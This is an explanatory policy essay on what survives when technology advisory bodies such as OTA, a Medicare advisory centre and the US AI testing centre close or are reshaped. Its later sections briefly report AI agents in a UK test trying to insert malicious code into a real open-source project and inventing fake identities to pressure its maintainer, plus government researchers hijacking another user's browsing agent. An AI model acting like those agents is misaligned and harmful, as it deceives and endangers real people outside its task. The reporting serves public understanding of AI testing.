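The latest bill to revive OTA dates from 29 October 2026. Its five sponsors, one of them a Republican, want to rename the agency the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and companies for up to a year. The deadline addresses the complaint that OTA was slow. But giving quick answers is already the Congressional Research Service's job, so the new office might again be accused of duplication. The bill specifies no funding, and Congress had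 only about two months left to pass it.

In the meantime, members of Congress have been writing AI laws with limited help. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes AI companies' lobbyists circulating draft bills. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A committee would need to know whether anyone could demonstrate such a risk before a model's release, and OTA could have studied that. The federation wants OTA back, so it has a reason to stress how little help members get. Fellowship programmes do place some technologists in congressional offices.

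### How much did Congress lose?

OTA's critics would say that Congress lost much less than this suggests. In 1970, before OTA existed, the most radical of them, the economist Larry Ruff, told a House committee that technology assessment was impossible because societies are too complex for anyone to trace a technology's effects, even in hindsight. He also said that markets generally guided technology well. If Ruff was right, Congress lost nothing when OTA closed. His is a good argument against sweeping forecasts, but much of OTA's best work was narrower. The lie detector study assessed whether a test worked, and the vaccine study assessed whether Medicare would get good value.

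The complaint about speed is more persuasive, because a full assessment could easily arrive after the vote it was meant to inform. OTA's defenders reply that its staff also testified, gave briefings and wrote short memos. An analyst who had just spent two years on a subject could answer a question about it the same day. This informal help is poorly documented, so it is hard to say how often Congress used it.

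Accusations that OTA was biased go back at least to 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies always matched Senator Edward Kennedy's views. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until January 1995, so Republicans had some reason to be suspicious. But even the Heritage Foundation, which accused OTA of bias on missile defence, thought its quality controls were as careful as those of Congress's other agencies. OTA's director chose three experts to review Ashton Carter's missile defence paper, and they supported the paper, though Heritage complained that they were already unsympathetic to the programme.

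The most damaging criticism may come from a supporter of revival, the Federation of American Scientists. Its *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. This would help explain why so few fought for it in 1995 and why later attempts to revive it have failed. It also implies that most members noticed little loss, though they may have gone on relying on colleagues and committees that had used OTA.

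The same article shows why new funding would not restore the old service immediately. By 1977 OTA's first director had resigned, the Republican vice chairman of its board had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the agency. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights. OTA took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust, and a revived office would probably need years to do the same.

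### The copies abroad

OTA's design has lasted longer in Europe. France's parliament created an office for assessing science and technology in 1983, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began work in 1989, and Germany's parliament followed in 1990. All three are still open.

None of these offices is an exact copy. Members of the French parliament lead its studies themselves, while the German parliament hires a research institute to run its office. Britain's office mostly writes short briefings, so it avoids the complaint about slow reports but does less original analysis. The design doesn't guarantee survival either. Denmark's parliament stopped funding its Board of Technology in 2011, and the board had to continue as a private foundation. American legislators can read these offices' reports but cannot ask them to study an American bill.

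### What had returned by December 2026

| Function | How long it was missing | How fully it has returned |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time science adviser and office in the White House | January 1973 to May 1976: 3 years and 3 months, with Stever as a part-time substitute | Almost fully, with a basis in law, though access depends on the president |
| Standing outside council with PSAC's rank | January 1973 to 1990: about 17 years, with weaker committees in between | Mostly, but it has less privacy and a president can let it lapse |
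| Weapons advice to the president from outside the Defense Department | January 1973 to at least May 1976 | Unevenly: it is among OSTP's legal duties, but presidents have staffed it differently |
| Technology assessments by an agency of Congress | September 1995 to November 2002: 7 years | Partly: GAO made few before 2019, and its present capacity is unclear |
| Separate technology office under a bipartisan board of Congress | Since September 1995: 31 years | Not at all |

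## What do the success stories leave out?

The best evidence that advisory work lasts comes from a handful of cases, such as a law on lie detectors, two vaccines and a method for judging medical treatments. These are famous successes, so they are a poor guide to what usually happened. Some advice has also stayed in force for decades after the evidence for it went out of date, so it isn't always good for advice to last, although the successes make it easy to assume that it is.

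### Fifty reports out of 750

The success stories don't show how often OTA's work had a lasting effect. OTA's admirers could tell much the same stories if only five of its roughly 750 publications had changed a decision that is still in force, a success rate below 1%, or if a hundred had and nobody had written about the other 95. More anecdotes won't settle the matter, because the people who collect them are looking for successes. For example, the archive of OTA's reports has a log of later references to the agency. One entry, the Federation of American Scientists' *American Chronicle*, notes that a 2008 article on unnecessary medical procedures cited an OTA report from 1978. A log like this has no entries for the reports that nobody cited.

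Drawing 50 publications at random and tracing what happened to each would be fairer. The sample would probably include some obscure ones, like *An Evaluation of Railroad Safety* and *Emerging Food Marketing Technologies*, which are both in The Black Vault's online list of early titles, *OTA Reports 1972 1979*. The results for full assessments should appear separately, because the workshop proceedings and case studies among the 750 were unlikely to change a law by themselves.

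For each report, a researcher would find out who asked for it and what decision they were facing. The researcher would then read the bills, hearings and regulations on that subject over the next 20 years or so, whether or not they mentioned OTA, and interview committee aides, including some who disliked the report. A second researcher would judge the same material independently. Both would need to write down beforehand what counts as a changed decision, because almost any report can look influential to someone who has spent a month studying it.

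A sample of 50 is small, but it could distinguish a common result from a rare one. These are the usual 95% confidence ranges:

| Reports in the sample that changed a decision still in force | Likely number among all 750 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to about 50 |
| 2 | about 4 to 100 |
| 5 | about 25 to 165 |
| 15 | about 135 to 335 |

Finding fifteen reports with lasting effects would support the optimistic view, because such effects would then be a regular result of OTA's work, even if not the typical one. Finding two or fewer would mean that the famous cases are exceptions and that a randomly chosen OTA report probably changed nothing that lasted.

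OTA could have been worth the money even if few of its publications had a lasting effect. Its 1995 budget, divided by the number of publications in an average year, comes to roughly $600,000 each. If one in 25 had a lasting effect, each such effect cost about $15 million. That is cheap for adding a vaccine to Medicare but expensive for a small centre that conserves cemetery monuments.

The sample would still not show what Congress would have done without OTA. A researcher could estimate this by looking at what Congress did on subjects where committees requested a study but OTA's board turned it down. If Congress acted as often on those subjects as on the ones OTA studied, OTA's reports deserve little credit for what followed them. The comparison would be imperfect, because the board presumably approved the more pressing requests.

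OTA's last reports would be worth studying separately because they could show how the closure affected Congress's use of the office's work. Analysts who finished a study in 1985 had ten years to brief committees on it, while those who finished one in the summer of 1995 had a few weeks. If the closure mattered, Congress should have acted less often on the late reports. But Republicans took over Congress that year with different priorities, which could also have made it less likely to act on them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether Congress also acted less often on National Academies reports from 1995 than on those from 1985.

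### Ideas that lose their source

Even a careful study would miss influence that left no trace, and there may have been a lot of it. The sociologist Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research, argued in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* that policymakers only occasionally take an answer directly from a study. In an earlier article, from 1977, she wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

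In this account, findings reach officials through colleagues, newspapers, conferences and lobbyists, mixed with findings from elsewhere. They gradually change what officials see as a problem or a sensible remedy. By the time a decision comes up, an official may have forgotten where the idea came from. The decision can also be hard to identify, because policy often builds up from small steps, such as a phrase in a memo or a line in a budget, that nobody regards as the decision at the time.

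A hypothetical 1984 report recommends charging factories for each tonne of waste instead of setting a limit. A committee aide reads it and later goes to work for a governor, who introduces a charge in 1989. In 1996 a senator proposes a national charge and points to the governor's success. The report may have been essential, but the senator has never heard of it, so neither a search of the hearings nor an interview with the senator would reveal the connection.

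If Weiss is right, OTA and PSAC probably had more influence than citations suggest, but it is very hard to show that any particular report had influence. An official who absorbed an idea and forgot its source leaves the same records as one who never saw the report, so nobody can refute a claim that a favourite study had hidden influence. Weiss's account is a good reason not to treat a lack of citations as proof of failure, but it isn't a reason to treat it as evidence of success. Ideas that spread this way also tend to have several sources, as the warnings about carbon dioxide did in the 1960s, so removing one report might change little.

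An unusual number can sometimes show that one report drew on another, just as the invented streets that mapmakers have added to their maps help them recognise copies. For example, OTA's figure of 47 innocent people reappeared in the Senate's report on polygraphs.

### What Owens found in Britain

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution has been studied as closely as OTA needs to be. It advised the British government from 1970 until a new coalition government abolished it in 2011. It had about 14 part-time members and a small secretariat, and it usually chose its own subjects. Susan Owens, an environmental policy scholar, was a member for ten years.

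*Knowledge, policy, and expertise* (Owens, 2015) covers the commission's whole life. Owens interviewed people who had dealt with it and listed all its reports alongside the government's responses, so her material includes failures as well as successes. She also compared four accounts of what advisers do: supply rational analysis, give politicians cover for what they already want, change how people understand a problem, or help to settle where science ends and politics begins. Owens thought a combination of the last two was the most promising, partly because the same committee could play different roles at different times.

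In *The Enigma of Expertise*, a review of Owens's book, the Oxford law professor Fisher reports that Owens found both "direct hits" and cases where the commission slowly changed how people framed an issue. *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, an earlier article by Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006), gives examples of each. It credits a 1983 report with persuading the government to reverse its position and support lead-free petrol. This is good evidence of influence because ministers had been pursuing a different policy.

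Some advice took much longer to become policy. In 1976 the commission proposed *integrated pollution control*, under which regulators consider a factory's effects on air, water and land together, so that the factory cannot reduce one kind of pollution by increasing another. The government at the time found this too radical, but Parliament adopted a version in 1990. In 2000 the commission proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, and the government adopted that goal within a few years.

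Other reports had little effect, at least at first. By 2006 the government had failed to respond to two, one on transport and one on aviation. Lawton and colleagues think governments of any party find such subjects very hard, because these subjects involve how people live as well as what factories emit. A 2002 report on environmental planning attracted little interest. But a formal response is a weak measure of influence, since the government replied to nearly everything and could reply politely without committing to anything.

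According to Fisher, Owens found that much of the commission's success came when its recommendations "resonated with the political temper of the times". This makes it harder to credit the commission, because those policies are the ones ministers were most likely to adopt without being advised to. The reversal on leaded petrol deserves more weight than a recommendation that ministers were already inclined to accept.

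The commission was still open in 1990, so integrated pollution control doesn't show that an old report can influence policy after the body that wrote it has closed. For fourteen years the commission's members could explain the proposal, answer objections and raise it with each new set of ministers. OTA's staff could not do this after 1995. Owens's book came out only four years after the commission closed, too soon to tell how the commission's last reports would do without it.

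Owens and her co-authors were insiders, so they had some reason to think well of the commission. But Fisher saw no sign in the book that Owens was defending it, and the book includes the reports that were neglected. It is better evidence than the usual recollections of former advisers.

### A Medicare ban based on a 1981 report

OTA's early work on health helped persuade Congress to create the National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978. Blumenthal (1983) describes the Center's short history in *Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology*. Congress authorised $73 million over three years but provided only $7.8 million. The Center's most successful work was advising Medicare on which treatments to pay for. It answered more than 70 requests and advised against payment in about 40% of its opinions. Medicare followed its advice in almost every case.

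The American Medical Association and an association of device manufacturers opposed renewing the Center, and officials in the new Reagan administration saw it as a symbol of regulation. In 1981 Congress renewed the Center's legal authority but gave it no money for the coming fiscal year, and the Center closed that October. Fourteen years later Congress closed OTA in the same way.

In May 1981, five months before it closed, the Center sent Medicare's administrators an 11-page report on gender reassignment surgery. The fullest account of what followed is the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *NCD 140.3, Transsexual Surgery* (2014), the ruling that eventually ended Medicare's ban on covering the surgery. The Center had summarised nine studies of patients' results, eight of which reported that most patients were better adjusted after surgery. But complications were frequent, and the Center thought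 there were too few well-controlled, long-term studies. It concluded that the surgery was still experimental and recommended that Medicare not cover it "at this time".

The first challenge came within a year, in April 1982, when the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California sent Medicare's administrators letters and sworn statements from doctors and therapists who considered the surgery necessary. A panel of the administrators' own physicians voted five to two against passing this material on for a new assessment, on the grounds that it contained no substantial new evidence. In August 1989 the government published the ban in a list of its national coverage decisions, partly in the Center's words, though the analysis was by then eight years old and nobody had updated it.

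The ban applied to every Medicare patient, whatever their doctor thought. Denee Mallon, a patient, challenged it in 2013. She had faced questions about being too old for the operation, and Courthouse News quotes her as saying that she might have another 20 years of active life. Her experts cited three decades of newer research. In one study, the rate of fistulas, a serious complication in which an abnormal opening forms between organs, fell from 18% in operations before 1986 to 1% over the following decade. Another, from 1990, found that patients who had surgery immediately were doing much better than patients who waited two years.

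On 30 May 2014 the HHS Departmental Appeals Board ruled that the ban was no longer reasonable, even if it had been when the government adopted it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which by then ran Medicare, did not defend the ban or dispute any of the new evidence. The board therefore heard only one side, so its medical conclusions warrant some caution. But CMS's silence also suggests that it had no good defense of its own nationwide rule.

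The ruling left decisions on individual patients to Medicare's local contractors, so it did not guarantee that Medicare would pay. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2016), a specialist blog, the government did not publish a new review of the evidence until June 2016, 35 years after the Center's report. That review found the benefits for Medicare patients still uncertain and left the decisions with the contractors. People can disagree about whether Medicare should pay for this surgery, but few would want that decision based on studies from the 1970s.

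By the tests used for PSAC and OTA, the Center's report was a great success. Officials used it after the Center closed, and it shaped a national decision. Medicare usually followed the Center's advice, which suggests a different recommendation would probably have produced a different rule. Those tests measure how much influence a report had, not whether it was good influence.

It is less clear that closing the Center caused the delay. Blumenthal notes that the government soon revived the job of advising Medicare in a smaller unit elsewhere in the health department, with a much smaller budget and less experienced staff. In 1983 Congress also created a commission on Medicare payments with a similar advisory role. OTA's director appointed its members. So others could have looked at the surgery again. In 1982 the physicians' panel decided not to ask for a new assessment, and it might have done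 the same if the Center had still been open. The closure probably made a correction less likely, but it was not the only obstacle.

This case also has a selection problem, because people know about it through a patient who brought a challenge and won. The Center advised against paying for many other treatments, and outside analysts credited some of those decisions with saving Medicare between $100 million and several billion dollars. Some of that other advice may also have gone out of date, and some may still be sound. Well-known cases, whether failures or successes, are a poor guide to the typical report.

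### The 10 to 20 percent claim

OTA's reports also contain figures that people kept repeating long after they were out of date. In the late 1970s, for example, OTA cited an estimate that only 10 to 20% of the medical procedures then in use had been shown to be effective in controlled trials, which compare patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't.

The estimate had a weak basis. *The making of an urban medical myth*, an article in a Canadian medical journal, traces it to informal remarks by the epidemiologist Kerr White. White was referring to a 1963 study that used two surveys of 19 family doctors. The article describes White as an OTA epidemiologist, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of Medical Technologies* (1978) lists him among its outside advisers. That report gave health technology assessment its four-step framework, so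 the same OTA programme helped to spread both a useful method and a doubtful number.

As people repeated the claim, a rough estimate about procedures and controlled trials became the statement that only 10 to 15% of conventional medicine had any evidence behind it. Medical journals were still correcting that statement almost 40 years later. OTA does not deserve all the blame. *Gaps between best evidence and practice*, an Australian article from 2004, points out that White and Archie Cochrane, both influential, made similar claims themselves. But an official report made the number look more respectable than a remark at a meeting would have.

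The original figure was not necessarily wrong. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that researchers in the early 2000s thought high-quality evidence supported between a quarter and a half of treatments, while a stricter estimate from 2020, based on 151 studies, was 10%. These estimates used different definitions of good evidence, so they cannot confirm or refute what OTA wrote about the 1970s. But people quoted OTA's guess about 1970s medicine as if it were a measurement of medicine in a different decade.

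The number is distinctive enough to trace from one author to the next, which at least helps with Weiss's problem of untraceable influence. It shows that people kept using OTA's work for decades without checking where the number came from.

### Who would have corrected them?

An open office does not always correct its mistakes. OTA, which closed in 1995, repeated the 10 to 20% figure in 1983. But until it closed, a doctor who doubted the figure could at least write to OTA, which had a reputation to protect and could issue a new estimate with the same authority as the old one. OTA sometimes responded well to such complaints, as it did over the flu vaccine.

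After OTA closed, a doctor could still publish a correction to one of its reports in a medical journal, but a congressional aide who found the report online would probably never see it. The archives preserve the reports as OTA's staff left them. Historians want that, but a search can turn up a 1978 estimate with no warning that it is out of date. Former staff can correct the record in interviews and articles but can't issue a new edition in OTA's name.

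Regular review could make a finding much less likely to be out of date. Suppose new evidence has a 5% chance of overturning a finding each year. After 30 years without a review, the chance that the finding is out of date is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If someone checks it every five years and fixes any error, the chance averages about 12%. The 5% is only an illustration, and findings age at very different speeds. OTA's arithmetic on how lie detector screening catches innocent people will always be correct, while a vaccine's price can change within a year.

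Getting advice written into a rule helps it survive whether or not it is still right. Advisers can reduce this danger by recommending that the rule expire after a fixed period or that a named agency review it. The Center's advice on surgery was explicitly provisional, but nobody was required to review it. A ten-year deadline, for example, would have forced Medicare's administrators to reconsider the evidence in the early 1990s. But a review date also gives opponents of a good rule a regular chance to remove it, perhaps when the advisers who proposed it are no longer there to defend it.

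## What has lasted when US government AI bodies closed or were reshaped?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to study what AI meant for American security. The commission closed on schedule on 1 October 2021, but anyone can still read and use its advice. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which opened as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, is still open, but it has changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026. Since June it has also faced limits on what it can publish, and much of what it learned this year is not available to the public.

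### A commission that planned its own ending

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, which included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It sent Congress recommendations in batches, in time for the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Its final report, in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long and included draft wording for bills and executive orders, so aides did not have to write their own from scratch.

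Congress had already adopted some of their advice by then. The defence act that became law on 1 January 2021 put the Pentagon's AI centre directly under the deputy secretary of defence, roughly as the commission had asked. It also set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers the kind of computing power and data that large companies have. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion to develop and make computer chips in the United States, which the commission had also urged. The Commerce Department was still awarding money under that act in the second half of 2026, according to the news listing of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory.

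The research resource is still only a pilot programme, which began in 2024. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passes the bill, the resource will be a case of delayed uptake, about five years after the commission closed. The commission would deserve only part of the credit, because researchers at Stanford had also campaigned for the resource and members of both parties had introduced a bill for the task force in 2020. The chip subsidies also had other supporters, including the chip companies, and the worldwide shortage during the pandemic was a stronger argument for them than any report could be.

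Congress was less interested in the commission's plans for new institutions. It did not create an academy to train digital specialists for the government, or a White House technology council led by the vice president. The commission wanted a National Technology Foundation, but Congress added a technology directorate to the existing National Science Foundation.

Schmidt then paid for a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which started work the same month the commission closed. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became its president, and other staff moved with him. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair, joined the board. The project kept many of the commission's people together and continued part of its work, publishing new reports on AI and competition with China. But it has no official standing, so agencies don't have to give it information, and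 it depends heavily on one donor who also invests in technology companies.

OTA's staff had no such employer to go to in 1995. They learned in the middle of their studies that the office would close, whereas the commissioners could plan their reports and their next jobs around a known date. A planned ending also does less damage to the advice. Nobody had to argue that the commission was biased, slow or redundant to close it, so members of Congress could keep citing its report without reviving a dispute about the commission. It is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a hostile administration abolished a testing centre. It's also an unusually favourable case, because Congress had asked for the advice and a rich chairman was willing to fund what came next.

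### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The commission had urged NIST to develop better ways of testing whether AI systems can be trusted. In November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do this work. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier probably did more to prompt this than the commission did. The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the government and the industry.

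Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and the first director of the US AI Safety Institute left within weeks. The institute lost the order behind it but stayed open and kept its funding. That left it much better placed to continue its work than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which still has its founding law but no money.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre kept testing models, though many observers had expected it to turn from safety to promoting the industry. That September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Britain had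 renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few months before the US change, and that institute also kept testing models, so dropping the word "safety" is weak evidence that the work has changed.

The centre's leadership became much less stable in 2026. In April the department hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

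On 2 June Trump signed an executive order requiring the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

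The rest of the new system is also largely secret. In August, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that many details of the process for advanced models remained confidential. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing these models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

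By 12 October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". That day Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

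On 8 November the Associated Press reported something similar, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the White House arrangement was informal and recent. Both stories rely on anonymous sources, but they came from different reporters and agree on the main point. It is unclear whether the three officials have formally changed jobs.

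### Has the centre started publishing again?

The centre still published some research after the reported order, although the Associated Press also wrote in November that it had stopped. On 17 July, about five weeks after the reported order, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It later published a joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and one of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In the autumn it issued advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. By 5 December it was asking for public comments on a draft guide to measuring *uplift*, meaning how much an AI system improves someone's ability to do a task, such as planning a cyberattack.

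All three model assessments are of Chinese systems. NIST's late November listing of the centre's news includes no full assessment of an American company's model since the joint tests with Britain at the end of 2024. So the centre had published little on American models for about a year and a half before the June order. The order may have changed less for the public than the headlines suggested, though it also stopped the centre from choosing to publish more.

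If the centre publishes the weaknesses it finds in Chinese models but keeps similar findings about American models private, readers may conclude that American models are safer than they are. The administration has reason to like reports of weaknesses in Chinese models, and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the centre for such reports in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. The assessments of Chinese models do include some comparisons with American ones. For example, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the test. But a model used for comparison usually gets much less attention than the one under review.

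On 26 June, Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". By August, more members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. There is no public sign of a general return to publishing assessments of American models.

### What has Congress done?

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer puts its total budget at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

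The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, considered $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew one that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

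An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year, as OTA's history shows. But a law would make it harder for a president to close the centre simply by reorganising. It could also help with hiring, since a specialist may be reluctant to leave a well-paid job for an office that a Commerce Secretary can rename or dissolve.

It is unclear whether the full House has voted on the bill. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker in mid-September to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. In November the Associated Press still put the centre's budget at $10 million. If the Senate and House do not both pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse with this Congress and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

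### What is still in use?

The centre still has testing agreements with leading developers, but on different terms. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and Trump's AI plan. That month, the department removed the web page about the three new agreements without explanation. Testing continued through at least July, and in October Reuters still described the centre as part of the administration's system for testing models before release. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating, and nobody has to act on the results.

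The agreements have produced at least one clear benefit. In 2025 government researchers combined newly discovered flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf, with a known method of hijacking such systems, and could take over another user's agent about half the time. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers had first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. OpenAI fixed them, and the fixes protect users whether or not the centre survives. The public knows about this work because OpenAI chose to describe it.

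**Technical guidance.** The centre has kept writing guidance through both of its name changes. One draft covers how to run automated *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions used to score AI models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. In a companion document on statistics, NIST warns that evaluators often confuse different meanings of a model's performance and misjudge how uncertain their results are.

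For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator only cares about those 100 questions, the only uncertainty in the 80% score comes from any randomness in the model's answers. If the questions stand in for thousands of similar ones, the choice of questions adds uncertainty too. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the true score could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and another model that scored 84% might be no better.

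These documents are public, so other testers could keep using them if the centre closed. It's much harder to know how many do, because following the advice is voluntary and a developer that follows it doesn't have to tell anyone.

**Evaluation methods.** The centre still uses its own methods. Its GLM-5.2 assessment places models on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance, a model 400 points higher has a chance of about 91%. The centre judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and similar in cyberattack skills to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. The centre finished the assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2's release and made it public nine days later. OTA's full assessments took far longer, but their subjects were broader.

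The centre published an appendix on its method with the assessment, so others can criticise or copy the method. But methods go out of date as models improve. A set of problems that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy for all of them next year. Writing harder problems then depends on the centre, or another group with similar skills, staying active.

The US and British AI institutes have kept working together through the change of president. They tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, and Kimi K3 in 2026. One of the 2026 tests gave credit for each stage of turning a software flaw into a working attack. NIST reports that the model scored 32%, beating GLM-5.2, which had been the best openly downloadable model at such tasks. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

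The centre also founded an international network of government testing bodies in November 2024. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name but met again in Seoul in July 2026. If the American centre closed, the other nine could presumably continue, though they would lose a useful contact in the country where most leading developers are based.

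**Staff.** Transformer wrote in July that the centre was small but had some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who had worked on aligning models at OpenAI. He had joined under Biden, so at least one important person stayed after the centre was first renamed. The Associated Press mentions departures since then but gives no number. The planned move of three senior officials would keep their experience in the government but might leave fewer experienced people to run the tests.

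### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with far more money. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press says its budget is about eight times as large. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the American centre's loan as funding and the Associated Press does not, but both imply a UK budget of roughly $80 to $90 million a year.

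Money probably explains some of the difference in results. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. Outsiders can't tell whether the American centre's staff found nothing, found the same problems later, or found others that they and the companies kept private.

AISI also publishes results that embarrass companies, and sometimes itself. On 6 August, Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a routine test the week before. The agents also created fake identities to pressure the person in charge of the project into accepting the code. UK AISI said it was disclosing what it had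 found, what the findings meant and how it was responding. Other laboratories could then check whether their own tests might reach real people.

Like its American counterpart, AISI has no power to regulate companies, and a future British government could cut its budget or restrict what it says. But if that happened, outsiders would still have more past findings from AISI than they have from the American centre.

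### Why a halt to publication can do more harm than a closure

OTA's reports stayed public after it closed, so anyone could still use or criticise them. An office that stays open but shares its findings only with the White House and the companies can still influence them. However, nobody else can use or challenge those findings, now or after the office closes.

Suppose the centre discovers that a popular model will help break into hospital computers if told the job is a training exercise. It tells the developer, which fixes the problem within a week. This does a lot of good, but four other companies may have models with the same weakness, and a hospital that bought an older version may still be using it. A state legislator deciding whether to require outside testing would not know that such testing had caught something serious. If the centre then closes, the next testers may have to rediscover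 the problem.

Releasing the findings years later, as happened with Richard Garwin's supersonic transport report, would not help much. A finding about a particular AI model may matter for only a few months, until the developer replaces the model. If the government releases the finding in 2031, it will mainly help researchers studying how testing worked.

Unpublished findings sometimes survive. Staff remember them, companies keep their copies, and people with security clearances may read the files. Garwin and Hans Bethe explained the main idea of PSAC's secret work on missile defence in a magazine. Someone could also request the centre's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information. Those exemptions probably cover many of the most interesting results. Employees who leave can use their skill at testing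 models in another job, but they may not be able to take the findings with them.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. Publishing the exact steps of an attack before a company has fixed the weakness would help criminals. Companies may also share less with a government office that publishes everything, and since the agreements are voluntary, they could refuse. These reasons justify delaying publication and removing dangerous details, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the fact that a test took place, the general kind of weakness it found, or whether the developer fixed it.

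A closure would still be worse in some ways, because the private testing does protect people. If the centre finds and quietly fixes ten serious flaws a year, those fixes may do more good than many excellent reports. Whether losing the testing would be worse than losing the publications depends on how many flaws the centre finds that companies and other testers would miss, and that number is very hard to estimate now that the centre has stopped publishing.

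### Could moving closer to the White House help?

Some people think the centre would have more influence, and perhaps more money, if its staff worked more closely with the president's advisers. Events in mid-2026 support their view. The administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later restored access. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested Mythos days before the block, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on what happened. The people with influence were mostly White House officials, the Treasury Secretary and business leaders. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration came after the White House's first response.

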